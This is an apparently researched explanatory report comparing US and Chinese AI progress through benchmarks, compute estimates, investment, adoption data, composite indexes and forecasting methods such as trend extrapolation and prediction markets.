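That figure came from an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, an American research service. According to the Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), it compares DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, with Anthropic's best model, which scored 83.4. Unlike an Arena rating, a LiveBench score has a meaningful zero, so percentage comparisons make sense. But percentage differences between scores shrink as the scores approach 100, and the DeepSeek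 model's shortfall from a perfect score was about 14% larger than the Anthropic model's. The DeepSeek model also ranked only sixth, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

The best protection against national bias is a test that other people can repeat. Because the Chinese models have open weights, outsiders can run them on the public benchmarks and compare the results with CAISI's. Epoch AI closely agrees with CAISI on DeepSeek V4, which is good evidence that CAISI did not invent or inflate the lag. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, even though people keep describing China as catching up.

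### The gap in December 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of Kimi K3, on October 23, 2026. news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that in Moonshot's own tests, the model scored 65.7% on a benchmark of command-line work, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model also passed GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index.

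The top American score rose soon afterward. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* gave it a record 174 points on the ECI, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it later that month. Epoch AI's September trend line had projected about 168 points by November, so Fable 5.2's score came roughly five months ahead of the trend.

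Tom's Hardware reports Artificial Analysis index scores of 65 for Fable 5.2 and 47 for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis had listed Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55. The score fell because the company changed its method, so scores from different months aren't comparable. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the top closed models at 11 to 12 points instead of 18, perhaps because it used another version of the index.

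No ECI score is available for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a hypothetical score shows how the two gaps may have diverged. Suppose it would score 162, almost five points more than Kimi K3, which would be a large gain in three months. American models passed 162 in about May 2026, so the backward-looking gap in early December would be about seven months. Closing the remaining 12-point gap would take a year at China's recent pace of 12 points a year.

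Other estimates are similar. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI finding that GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests that the overall gap could now be as large as nine months. The nine-month figure is partly a guess about the effects of tighter chip rules and better defenses against distillation. A reasonable central estimate is that the gap has been about seven months and will be longer in the future.

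Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, launched in mid-November, could change that estimate. Alibaba claims that it rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's models (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*). But Alibaba has not released the weights, so CAISI can't run the model on its own servers, as it did with DeepSeek V4.

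## Compute, adoption and combined national rankings

Companies rarely publish how much compute they have, so researchers infer it from chip sales, from the power and cooling equipment at data centers, and from permits and satellite images. They usually give the result in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one unit is the speed of an H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia launched in 2022. To convert another chip, they divide its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. Huawei's Ascend 910C is about 0.76 H100e and Nvidia's B200 is about 2.5. Because this method compares only peak speeds, it leaves out memory and networking, which also affect how fast a model trains.

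### Compute estimates from chip sales

Stanford HAI estimates that the world had AI compute equivalent to 17.1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, based on the main chip designers' revenue and financial disclosures and on analysts' reports. Based on the same sales, the chips have a combined power rating of 11.8 gigawatts (GW). Multiplying by about 2.5 to allow for cooling, networking and other equipment gives an estimated total of 29.6 GW.

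Sales figures are much less informative about countries, because a chip sold to a firm in Singapore may end up in Malaysia, used by a customer in Beijing. An estimate for China has to add up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling is the hardest part to estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts it at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips were about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, and a third of the compute it can use to train the most advanced models.

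ChinaTalk's supply-side sum came to about 2.7 million H100e. A second writer there tried to check it from the demand side, without seeing the first result, and got 2.8 million. The ChinaTalk calculation goes like this:

- Running all of China's AI services takes about 237,000 H100e working continuously.
- Chips in service are busy about 55% of the time, so the services need 237,000 / 0.55 ≈ 431,000.
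- Training adds about 128,000, for a total of roughly 558,000.
- Only about 20% of all the chips in China are operating at any moment, so the full stock is 558,000 / 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the last step multiplies everything by five, based on a guessed share of 20%. The author considers any share from 10% to 30% plausible, which puts the stock between 1.9 million and 5.6 million.

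Chinese reports give computing power in exaflops. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* cites a projection of 2,576.5 exaflops for 2026 from the research company IDC and the server maker Inspur. That equals about 2.6 million H100e if the operations are 16-bit, the usual basis for IDC's figures, or 1.3 million if they are 8-bit. The highest recent estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian news report, the institute estimates that China has 4.6 million H100e in 2026, including about 1 million rented abroad. Overall, China appears to have a few million H100e, and nobody outside its government can give a much more exact figure.

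### What satellites show at Horinger

Researchers can also estimate compute one site at a time. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the compute at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI.

1. They measured the cooling units in satellite images and estimated how much heat the units could remove. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so this gives the power of the computing equipment, known as IT power. Four buildings could support 286 megawatts (MW).
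2. They looked for signs of activity, such as water vapor above a cooling tower or the colored traces that spinning fans leave in an image. Three of the four buildings were running.
3. They allowed for empty racks. About 76% of the racks in the area are reportedly occupied, which leaves 170 MW in the three buildings.
4. They assumed that each building holds the chips Huawei was selling about four months before it opened, which gives 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones.
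5. They converted the chips to a common unit. The 910Cs come to 105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100e, and the older chips raise the total to about 81,000.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the largest American site, which SpaceX's AI division owns in Memphis, Tennessee, has 1,112,000 H100e. Horinger has about 7% as much, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, or 3% to 13% of Colossus 2. Horinger's cooling implies a power capacity of 286 MW, and two other figures support this estimate by being fairly close to it. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the campus's electrical substation can supply 304 MW and its backup generators 230 MW.

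Colossus 2 has about 14 times the computing capacity of Huawei's Horinger site because it has 5.6 times as much IT power and its chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per megawatt. Less efficient chips also make Chinese compute more expensive. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the cost of that site at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100e, compared with $35.8 billion, or about $32,000 per H100e, for Colossus 2.

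The 7% figure compares two sites, not two countries. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, and a country could also spread its chips over many small sites. But small sites are less useful for training the largest models, so the size of a country's biggest sites still matters.

### Why the number of data centers says little

Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centers in the United States and 449 in China. It also counts more in Germany (529) and Britain (523) than in China, which can't be right as a ranking of AI compute. Stanford HAI warns that the count doesn't account for size, computing capacity or use. Colossus 2 and a small building that hosts company websites would each count once.

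Epoch AI defines an AI data center more narrowly, as one or more nearby buildings with a shared owner or operator and hardware specialized for AI. Even this definition wouldn't help without a measure of capacity. Horinger's north zone has almost the same three-story buildings as the other two zones but far fewer cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that it probably doesn't hold powerful AI chips and left it out.

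Capacity figures can also mislead. A site's total power is typically about 1.3 times its IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, so reports can give different numbers for the same site depending on which they use. Companies also announce capacity long before they build it. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed only 350 MW of cooling at a site that was supposed to have reached 1 GW. Global Times gives a planned capacity of 2 GW for the Galaxy campus in Inner Mongolia, while Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* gives 800 MW of IT capacity by the end of 2027, of which the developer had built 120 MW.

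The size of the American lead depends on which compute is being compared.

| What is compared | American lead |
|---|---|
| Number of data centers of any kind, 2025 | 12 times |
| All compute (The Freedom Frequency) | about 7 times |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger (Epoch AI) | about 14 times |
| Compute for training AI (Institute for Progress) | about 16 times |
| Chips made in 2026, if China could import or smuggle none (Institute for Progress) | 21 to 49 times |

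The lead in training compute is probably larger than the lead in all compute because so many of China's domestic chips sit in small clusters. People often overlook this distinction. For example, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives the 16-fold figure as the lead in AI computing power generally. The last row covers new chips rather than the existing stock, in a hypothetical scenario. Its range is wide because the Institute for Progress calculated the lead using both 4-bit and 8-bit performance, and Nvidia's latest chips run much faster with 4-bit numbers.

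These ratios all show a large American lead. The training figure is the most relevant to claims about who can train the biggest models, while the figure for all compute is better for claims about how many people and businesses a country can serve with AI.

### Private investment and what it leaves out

The 23-to-1 ratio in private AI investment compares $285.9 billion in the United States with $12.4 billion in China in 2025 (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). The ratio is unstable. *Quantifying the AI Gap* (Li and Yin, 2025) cites a ratio of nearly 12 to 1 for 2024, so it about doubled in a year. A few very large funding rounds for American startups can cause a change that large.

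Private investment means money that investors put into private companies, so it leaves out what large listed companies spend from their own revenue. It therefore excludes the more than $53 billion that Alibaba plans to invest in AI over three years and the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025, according to figures in Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. It also leaves out companies funded by their owners, such as DeepSeek, which developed its early models with funding from a Chinese hedge fund and no outside investors.

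| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |
| Big technology firms' capital spending, 2026 (Goldman Sachs, in Heffernan) | $764 billion | $102 billion | 7.5 |
| All domestic AI spending, 2026 (Chinese team in The Korea Times) | $840 billion | $220 billion | 3.8 |

The rows can't be added together. When Amazon invests in Anthropic and Anthropic uses the money to rent Amazon's servers, the same dollars can appear as private investment and later help pay for capital spending.

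Private investment totals also exclude state support, which is harder to add up. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that Inner Mongolia has signed about $27 billion of AI computing projects under a national program that moves data centers to regions with cheap electricity. That is more than twice China's private investment for 2025, although the projects will take years and companies may pay for much of the work. The American private total likewise leaves out public money, such as defense contracts.

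A dollar also buys different amounts in the two countries. Analysts who visited Galaxy put its cost at one-fifth that of comparable American projects, while Epoch AI's figures imply that China pays about two and a half times as much for each unit of compute. Both can be true if buildings and power are cheap in China but good chips are scarce. The 23-to-1 ratio is a reasonable measure of how much easier it is to finance an AI startup in the United States, but it doesn't measure the two countries' total effort well.

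### Jeffrey Ding's argument for diffusion

All this spending gives countries the capacity to use AI, but doesn't ensure that they use it well. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that using a general-purpose technology widely matters more than inventing it first. Such technologies, which include electricity and computers, keep improving, have uses in most industries, and need many further inventions before they bring economic gains. Because those gains are spread over the whole economy and take decades to arrive, a country gains little just from being first by a few years. Diffusion, the spread of the technology from the leading firms to everyone else, requires a large supply of ordinary engineers who can adapt it.

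Ding contrasts this with the more familiar theory that countries rise by dominating a new, fast-growing industry and collecting its profits. He tests the two theories against three industrial revolutions.

Ding credits Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution more to the spread of iron machinery through many industries than to cotton, a common explanation. That spread depended on Britain's mechanics and machine makers. France had excellent scientists but fewer people with such practical skills.

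In the second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, Germany dominated the new chemical industry, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. The United States trained many mechanical engineers, even though its universities were not the best in science. Its factories adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another.

During the third industrial revolution, Japan seemed likely to overtake the United States. By the 1980s it led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but American businesses spread computers through the economy more successfully, and Japan never caught up.

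This is good evidence that dominance in a glamorous industry is not enough. It is weaker evidence that diffusion was the decisive cause, since there are only three cases and the countries differed in many other ways. The United States of 1900 had a huge domestic market and plentiful resources, and Japan had a financial crash in the 1990s. The technology that matters is also harder to identify while it is spreading than a century later.

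If Ding is right, the measures to watch in AI are the supply of competent engineers and the share of ordinary firms that use AI productively. Chinese policy already puts a lot of weight on adoption. Chan (2026), in testimony to Congress, said that China's policymakers want to use AI as a tool and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. Whether they will succeed is disputed. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that China is most likely to dominate in applications, because of its record in advanced manufacturing and infrastructure. Ding has argued that China is much weaker at spreading technologies than at inventing them. The hospitals with paper records fit Ding's view better, while the factories fit Astral Codex Ten's.

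### Measuring adoption

Adoption data are less reliable than compute data. Microsoft estimated that 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 61% in Singapore, 44% in France, 28% in the United States and 16% in China. It based these estimates on activity on its own products, adjusted for each country's devices and internet access. This method is a particular problem for China, where people mostly use Chinese apps on their phones.

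Surveys give much higher numbers. China's official internet agency counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population. In the United States, a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55% of adults aged 18 to 64 had used it by August 2025. The surveys cover different age groups, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the United States is ahead in both kinds of data. It is easy to put China ahead by mistakenly comparing its survey with Microsoft's estimate for the United States.

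Use by businesses is closer to what Ding has in mind. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, with national shares ranging from 42% in Denmark to 5% in Romania. Such surveys usually record only whether a firm uses AI, so a company that uses it to translate emails counts as much as one that has redesigned its production line around it.

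Other common figures don't directly measure how widely a country uses AI. 80,000 Hours compares the 380 million monthly users of ByteDance's chatbot with ChatGPT, which has more than twice as many every week. Because ChatGPT's users are all over the world, this compares companies rather than countries. China's statistics bureau says the country uses several hundred trillion tokens a day. This shows how heavily people use AI but not how many people use it, because one agent working on one task can consume as many tokens as thousands of short questions. Li and Yin treat China's 51.1% share of new industrial robots in 2023 as a sign of AI adoption, though many factory robots only repeat a fixed movement.

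### Could frontier AI compound?

The main reply to Ding is that AI, unlike steam engines and electric motors, may be able to research its own successors. If better AI speeds up AI research, which produces still better AI, a small lead might become decisive before diffusion has time to matter. This feedback loop is known as recursive self-improvement, and Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, places it at the center of the American debate on technology controls. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a belief among strategic planners that the first country to reach AGI will dominate for a hundred years.

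Compounding does not automatically lengthen a lead, however. Suppose country B is six months behind country A, and AI doubles the speed of research once it reaches a certain level. A reaches that level first and makes a year's worth of ordinary progress in the six months before B gets there, which doubles the gap in capability. But B then also moves at double speed and needs only six months to reach the point where A was when B sped up, so it is still six months behind.

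The lag itself grows only if B is slower than A was at the same stage, most likely because B is short of compute. The American lead in training compute therefore matters more if the reply is correct. The larger difference in capability could also matter if A can use it to lasting effect in those six months.

The two views also concern different kinds of power. A single agency could use a frontier model to break into foreign networks without waiting for farms and hospitals to adopt AI. Productivity, however, depends on that wider adoption. Very capable AI might speed up its own adoption, for example by digitizing paper records, but people would still have to buy equipment, change rules and retrain staff. Ding's argument therefore seems the better guide to economic strength over decades, while the reply is more persuasive about military and cyber power in the near future.

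### How a composite index is built

A composite index combines measures like these into one score. Its makers choose indicators and then normalize them, which means putting papers, dollars and percentages on a common scale, usually from 0 to 100. The most common method, min-max normalization, gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100. The makers then give each indicator a weight and combine the scores, usually by taking a weighted average, in which a very high score on one indicator can make up for a very low one on another. A geometric mean reduces this effect. Scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 50 but a geometric mean of 30.

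Three well-known indexes make these choices differently. Tortoise, which owns the second one, bought the British newspaper *The Observer* in 2025, and the index now carries the newspaper's name.

| Index | What it assesses | Indicators | Weights | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, 2025 | A country's AI activity, from research to public opinion | About 40 | Stanford's defaults, which users can change | 1st, with 79 | 2nd, with 37 |
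| Tortoise's Global AI Index, 2024 | Investment, innovation and implementation | 122 | Set by Tortoise with expert advice | 1st, with 100 | 2nd, with 54 |
| Oxford Insights' readiness index, 2024 | How ready a government is to use AI in public services | 40 | Three groups of indicators, counted equally | 1st, with 87 | 23rd, with 72 |

China has its highest score but its lowest rank in the Oxford Insights index. Scores in that index are close together because many countries have decent public institutions and internet access, which are far more common than large AI industries. Scores from different indexes can't be compared, and a rank alone doesn't show whether the next country is far behind or almost level.

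### How weights reverse a ranking

Suppose an index has three indicators: notable models, AI papers and the share of people who use AI. Its makers give a country 100 points each for 50 models, 100,000 papers and 80% of people using AI.

| Indicator | Country A | Country B | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 40 | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| AI papers | 30,000 | 60,000 | 30 | 60 |
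| People who use AI | 40% | 56% | 50 | 70 |

Someone who thinks the best models matter most might give them half the weight and the other two a quarter each:

- A: 0.5 × 80 + 0.25 × 30 + 0.25 × 50 = 60
- B: 0.5 × 40 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.25 × 70 = 52.5

Someone with no strong view might weight all three equally:

- A: (80 + 30 + 50) / 3 = 53.3
- B: (40 + 60 + 70) / 3 = 56.7

A leads with the first set of weights and B with the second, and both sets are defensible. If the other two indicators share the remaining weight equally, the order changes when models have about 38% of the weight. The ranking also depends on how the indicators are normalized. Min-max scaling with only these two countries would give the leader on each indicator 100 and the other country 0, however small the difference, and the first set of weights would then produce a tie.

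The makers of an index should therefore recalculate it with thousands of different sets of weights and report how often each country comes first. In this example, if every possible set of weights is equally likely, A comes first in 38% of cases and B in 62%, so calling either one the leader requires an argument about what matters. The makers should also drop each indicator in turn and try other methods of normalization and aggregation.

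Li and Yin's index is detailed enough for a simple version of this test. It scores the United States at 68.1 and China at 59.4 across seven dimensions. China leads only in social impact, which measures how far AI has spread in daily life. The United States stays ahead if the dimensions are weighted equally or if any one of them is left out. China moves ahead only if the weight on social impact rises from 10% to more than about 31%, with the other weights shrinking in proportion. A follower of Ding could defend that weight, so even this fairly stable result depends on how much adoption matters.

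Changing an index's weights can't correct for something the index doesn't measure. Li and Yin list no data on chips or data centers among their main sources, so their test would give the same result if China had as much compute as the United States.

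## Forecasting when one country will overtake another

The simplest way to forecast when one country will overtake another is trend extrapolation, which assumes that each country's score will keep changing at its recent rate. The crossing date is when the follower's trend passes the leader's, and finding it takes one division:

years to crossing = present gap / (follower's yearly gain − leader's yearly gain)

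Suppose the leader is 6 points ahead and gains 14 points a year.

| Follower's yearly gain | Gap closes each year by | Years to crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 6 points | 1 |
| 19 points | 5 points | 1.2 |
| 16 points | 2 points | 3 |
| 15 points | 1 point | 6 |
| 14 points | 0 points | never |

When two countries' trends are nearly parallel, a small error in either one can move the forecast crossing date by years, because the gap closes at a rate equal to the small difference between two much larger growth rates. For example, if the leader is 6 points ahead and gains 14 points a year, a follower that gains 15 points a year instead of 16 catches up three years later. The same one-point difference delays the crossing by only about ten weeks if the follower gains 19 points a year instead of 20.

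### The Allen Institute's 2019 forecast

*China May Overtake US in AI Research* (Cady and Etzioni, March 2019) applied this method to more than two million papers. Cady and Etzioni, who worked at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, took their data from Microsoft Academic Graph and counted a journal or conference paper as AI if the database placed it in the field "artificial intelligence". They then ranked each year's papers by citations.

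They assigned institutions to countries mostly by web address. They counted an institution as American if its address ended in .com or .edu, and as Chinese if its address ended in .cn or .hk or its name contained "China", "Chinese" or one of 11 other words, such as "Beijing" or "Tsinghua". A paper could count for both countries. These rules classified Alibaba as American because of its .com address and left out the Allen Institute, which uses .org. The Alibaba problem was small, since fewer than 2% of Chinese papers had any .com affiliation.

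In 2018 the United States had 29% of the most-cited 10% of papers and China had 26.5%. Cady and Etzioni fitted straight lines to the last five years of data and extended them. The lines crossed in 2019 for the most-cited 50% of papers, in early 2020 for the top 10% and in 2025 for the top 1%. Etzioni told GeekWire that the analysis probably understated China's current influence, because citations take time to accumulate.

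The top-10% forecast was fairly safe because the gap was only 2.5 points. If the gap was closing by 1 point a year instead of 1.5, the crossing would come ten months later. The top-1% forecast was much riskier because it extended a five-year trend by seven years.

A five-year trend can be a poor guide even to the next five years. Hung gives China's share of all AI papers at five-year intervals, so readers can easily check how well a line through two of the figures predicts the next one.

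| Line through | Year forecast | Forecast share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 and 2005 | 2010 | 31.7% | 28.7% |
| 2005 and 2010 | 2015 | 39.0% | 17.0% |
| 2010 and 2015 | 2020 | 5.4% | 20.6% |
| 2015 and 2020 | 2025 | 24.2% | 35.9% |

Only the first forecast came close. Hung's statistical tests found a break in China's trend in 2012, but such tests can't predict the next break because they only detect breaks in past data.

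Analysts disagree even about when one country overtook another in the past. Cady and Etzioni found that China passed the United States in the number of AI papers in 2006, and Hung's figures show the same. Yicai reports that China first led the world in AI research output in 2018. The dates may differ because the two countries were almost level again in 2016 and 2017, according to Hung.

### CSET's earlier crossing date

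In June 2020, Murdick and colleagues found that China had passed the United States in the top 1% of AI papers in 2018, seven years earlier than Cady and Etzioni had forecast. The year China passed the United States also varied by subfield.

| Field | China passed the EU | China passed the US |
|---|---|---|
| All AI | 2015 | 2018 |
| Computer vision | 2014 | 2017 |
| Robotics | 2017 | 2019 |
| Natural language processing | 2019 | not by 2019 |

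Murdick and colleagues suggest three reasons for the seven-year difference. The two teams defined AI differently, and their sets of papers overlapped by only 29%. CSET used the recorded locations of institutions instead of web addresses, which changed the country of 10% of the articles. CSET also used each paper's highest citation count from three databases, and kept every paper whose count tied at the 1% threshold. Cady and Etzioni used one database and didn't mention ties, which are common. The choice of database alone could move a crossing by one to three years.

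The treatment of joint papers may also have mattered. CSET left out papers that China and the United States shared, while Cady and Etzioni counted them for both. Leaving them out can't by itself change when the two countries' totals cross, because it removes the same number of papers from each. But CSET also left out papers shared with the EU, which probably removed more American papers than Chinese ones, since the United States has closer research ties with Europe.

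CSET's later work gives some reason to doubt the 2018 date. Murdick and colleagues noted that China's share is generally larger when the threshold is looser, so China should have drawn level in the top 5% before the top 1%. But CSET found that the two countries reached parity in the top 5% only in 2019, so China may not have drawn level in the top 1% until 2019 or later.

In the same CSET comparison, China's share of papers at 13 leading AI conferences rose from 13% in 2010 to 31% in 2019, while the American share fell from 55% to 51%. The gap narrowed by about 2.4 points a year, to 20 points in 2019. At that rate, China would overtake the United States at these conferences in 2027.

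### How the 2019 forecast has held up

The top-10% forecast looks right or nearly right. Poleg shows China ahead by 2022. ETO, CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, counts 59,577 highly cited AI articles with a Chinese affiliation from 2019 to 2024, and 43,026 with an American one. Highly cited articles make up about a tenth of each period's articles, so the threshold seems to be close to the top 10%. The figures pool six years, so they don't show when China overtook the United States, but China could hardly have built a 38% lead over the whole period if it had moved ahead only at the end. If China leads in the top 10%, it almost certainly leads in the top 50% too.

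Nobody can yet test the top-1% forecast properly. Papers from 2025 have had less than two years to collect citations, and Poleg's three-year wait would put a fair comparison in about 2028.

The closest substitute is Stanford HAI's list of the 100 most-cited papers, but it is much stricter. The top 1% of the 258,000 AI papers from 2024 would be about 2,600 papers, while the top 100 are the top 0.04%. The American lead on that list fell from 31 papers in 2021 to 24, 16 and then 5 in 2024. A straight line through those four figures reaches zero between the 2024 and 2025 lists. Since China does better at looser thresholds, it has probably already passed the United States in the top 1%. Stanford HAI also lists Hong Kong separately, while Cady and Etzioni counted it as part of China, which would strengthen China's position further.

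The 2025 forecast was therefore probably about right or somewhat late. By CSET's method, it was seven years late. On some other measures, China still hasn't passed the United States. Yicai cites data from the Nature Index, a database of papers in selected journals, showing that the United States had 42.9% of citations to AI-related papers in top journals in 2024 and China had 40.2%.

### Forecasts for AI models

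Forecasts for models have the same problem. In July 2026, just after Kimi K3 came out, scaling01 extended the American and Chinese trends on two indexes. On those trends, Chinese models would move ahead in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

One possible reason for such a difference is saturation, which happens when scores approach a maximum. The Artificial Analysis index runs from 0 to 100, while the ECI has no upper limit. Suppose a leader always has three times the follower's odds of solving a task:

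| Follower's score | Leader's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 75% | 90% | 15 points |
| 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 points |
| 98% | 99.3% | 1.3 points |

The gap almost disappears, although the leader's advantage in odds stays the same. A straight line fitted to the first three rows would wrongly predict that the follower is about to overtake the leader.

scaling01 knew about this problem and fitted S-shaped curves to the Artificial Analysis scores. The analysis also tried removing the compression near the top of the scale, and the fastest Chinese labs were still improving more quickly than American ones. Saturation therefore can't explain the whole difference between the two forecasts.

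The contents of the indexes probably matter more. Tests of agents and short coding tasks made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and companies can train directly for that kind of work. The Artificial Analysis forecast is therefore more relevant to who will sell the most useful everyday coding tool, while the forecast based on the ECI, the broader measure, is more relevant to who will have the most capable model.

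Even on one index, the forecast date depends on whose trend the forecaster extends. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 projected that Moonshot would pass Anthropic in February 2027, many months before China as a whole would pass the United States. On the ECI, Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year if the trend included an estimated score for Claude Mythos Preview, but 18.1 without it. Z.ai was gaining 16.2 and OpenAI 14.3. If Z.ai were five points behind OpenAI, it would catch up in 2.6 years at those rates. If OpenAI gained one more point a year, catching up would take more than five and a half years.

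Trends can also change abruptly. Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Models without this feature improved by only 6 points a year. A forecast that extended the slower trend for two years from that date would have been 16 points too low.

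A ranking can change even faster. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 fell from third in July to ninth by mid-September on the Artificial Analysis index, as American companies released new models.

In mid-2026, measures of the AI gap between the US and China differed even on whether it was growing. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI found it widening in May, while the Artificial Analysis index showed it holding steady. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured a drop from 9% in May to 6% in June. At that rate the gap would have closed in August, but China Daily reported in October that it was still around 3%.

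A forecast quoted in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* contains two further mistakes. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, an executive at an AI testing company, said that the lag of open-weight models was "collapsing exponentially" from ten months to four and would soon disappear. The first mistake is that his figures compare the top of the British institute's earlier range, six to ten months, with the bottom of its later one, four to seven. The midpoint fell only from 8 months to 5.5. The second is that a lag that shrinks exponentially never reaches zero. At the rate he described, it would go from 10 months to 4, then to 1.6, then to 0.6.

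### Forecasts by crowds and experts

People can also combine trends with everything else they know and state a probability. This works best when the question has an explicit resolution rule, which is a rule set in advance for deciding the answer.

Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025) asked the public which organization would lead Arena's text ranking on November 13, 2026. In January 2026, the crowd gave Chinese organizations a combined 10% chance and Google 41%. On an earlier Good Judgment Open question, for May 22, 2026, it had given Chinese organizations about 6%.

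Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, had similar odds. In May 2026, its prices implied an 8.5% chance that a Chinese company would have the top model on Arena at the end of the year. For the end of June, they implied 2.3%.

These questions have different rules, which could change the answer. A Chinese model that tied for first would not count in the December market, but Polymarket did count a tie in the June market. Good Judgment Open breaks ties by Arena score and then by number of votes. The wording of the June market was also ambiguous, because a Chinese model having the highest score "by" June 30 could mean on that date or at any time before it.

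The forecasters predicted the correct outcomes for May and June. State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, a page from an annual review of the field, shows that no Chinese model had reached first place in Arena's overall text ranking by July. But two outcomes are too few to show whether 2% was a better estimate than 6%. Checking that would require many forecasts, to see whether events given a 6% probability happen about 6% of the time.

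The State of AI Report also shows how a vague rule can decide whether a forecast counts as correct. In 2025 it predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American frontier "on a major leaderboard" within a year. In July 2026 it specified that the result should cover broad capability and that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar". Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) nevertheless counts the prediction as a hit because Kimi K3 came first on Arena's web development board, although this should have been a miss by the July standard.

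Its record since 2018 is 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, so 48% of its predictions fully came true. That doesn't show whether its authors are good forecasters, because they attach no probabilities and how good a 48% success rate is depends on how bold the predictions were.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives an example of stricter grading. The median expert on its panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models. The institute didn't count this, because the models were already out. This strictness means that everyone who answered the question was forecasting the same event.

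Experts speaking at conferences are usually less precise. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports on a January 2026 meeting in Beijing. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would surpass OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, thought three to five years was a realistic time for China to catch up. They may disagree less than they seem to, because China could catch up without surpassing the US. Lin gave a probability, but neither forecast can be graded without a measure of capability.

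### Forecasts based on causes

Lin's colleagues at the conference pointed to limited compute and American chip controls as the main obstacles. A causal model makes that kind of reasoning explicit. It estimates how changes in inputs such as chips, researchers and automated research would affect how fast each country's AI improves.

As an invented example, suppose two countries each gain 14 points a year on a capability index, 7 from extra compute and 7 from better methods, and the follower is 6 points behind.

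| What changes | Follower's speed | Leader's speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls halve the follower's gains from compute | 10.5 | 14 | Gap grows by 3.5 points a year |
| Chip imports raise those gains by half | 17.5 | 14 | Crossing in 1.7 years |
| Same imports, and AI speeds up the leader's work on methods by a quarter | 17.5 | 15.75 | Crossing in 3.4 years |
| Same imports, and new researchers speed up the follower's work on methods by a fifth | 18.9 | 14 | Crossing in 1.2 years |

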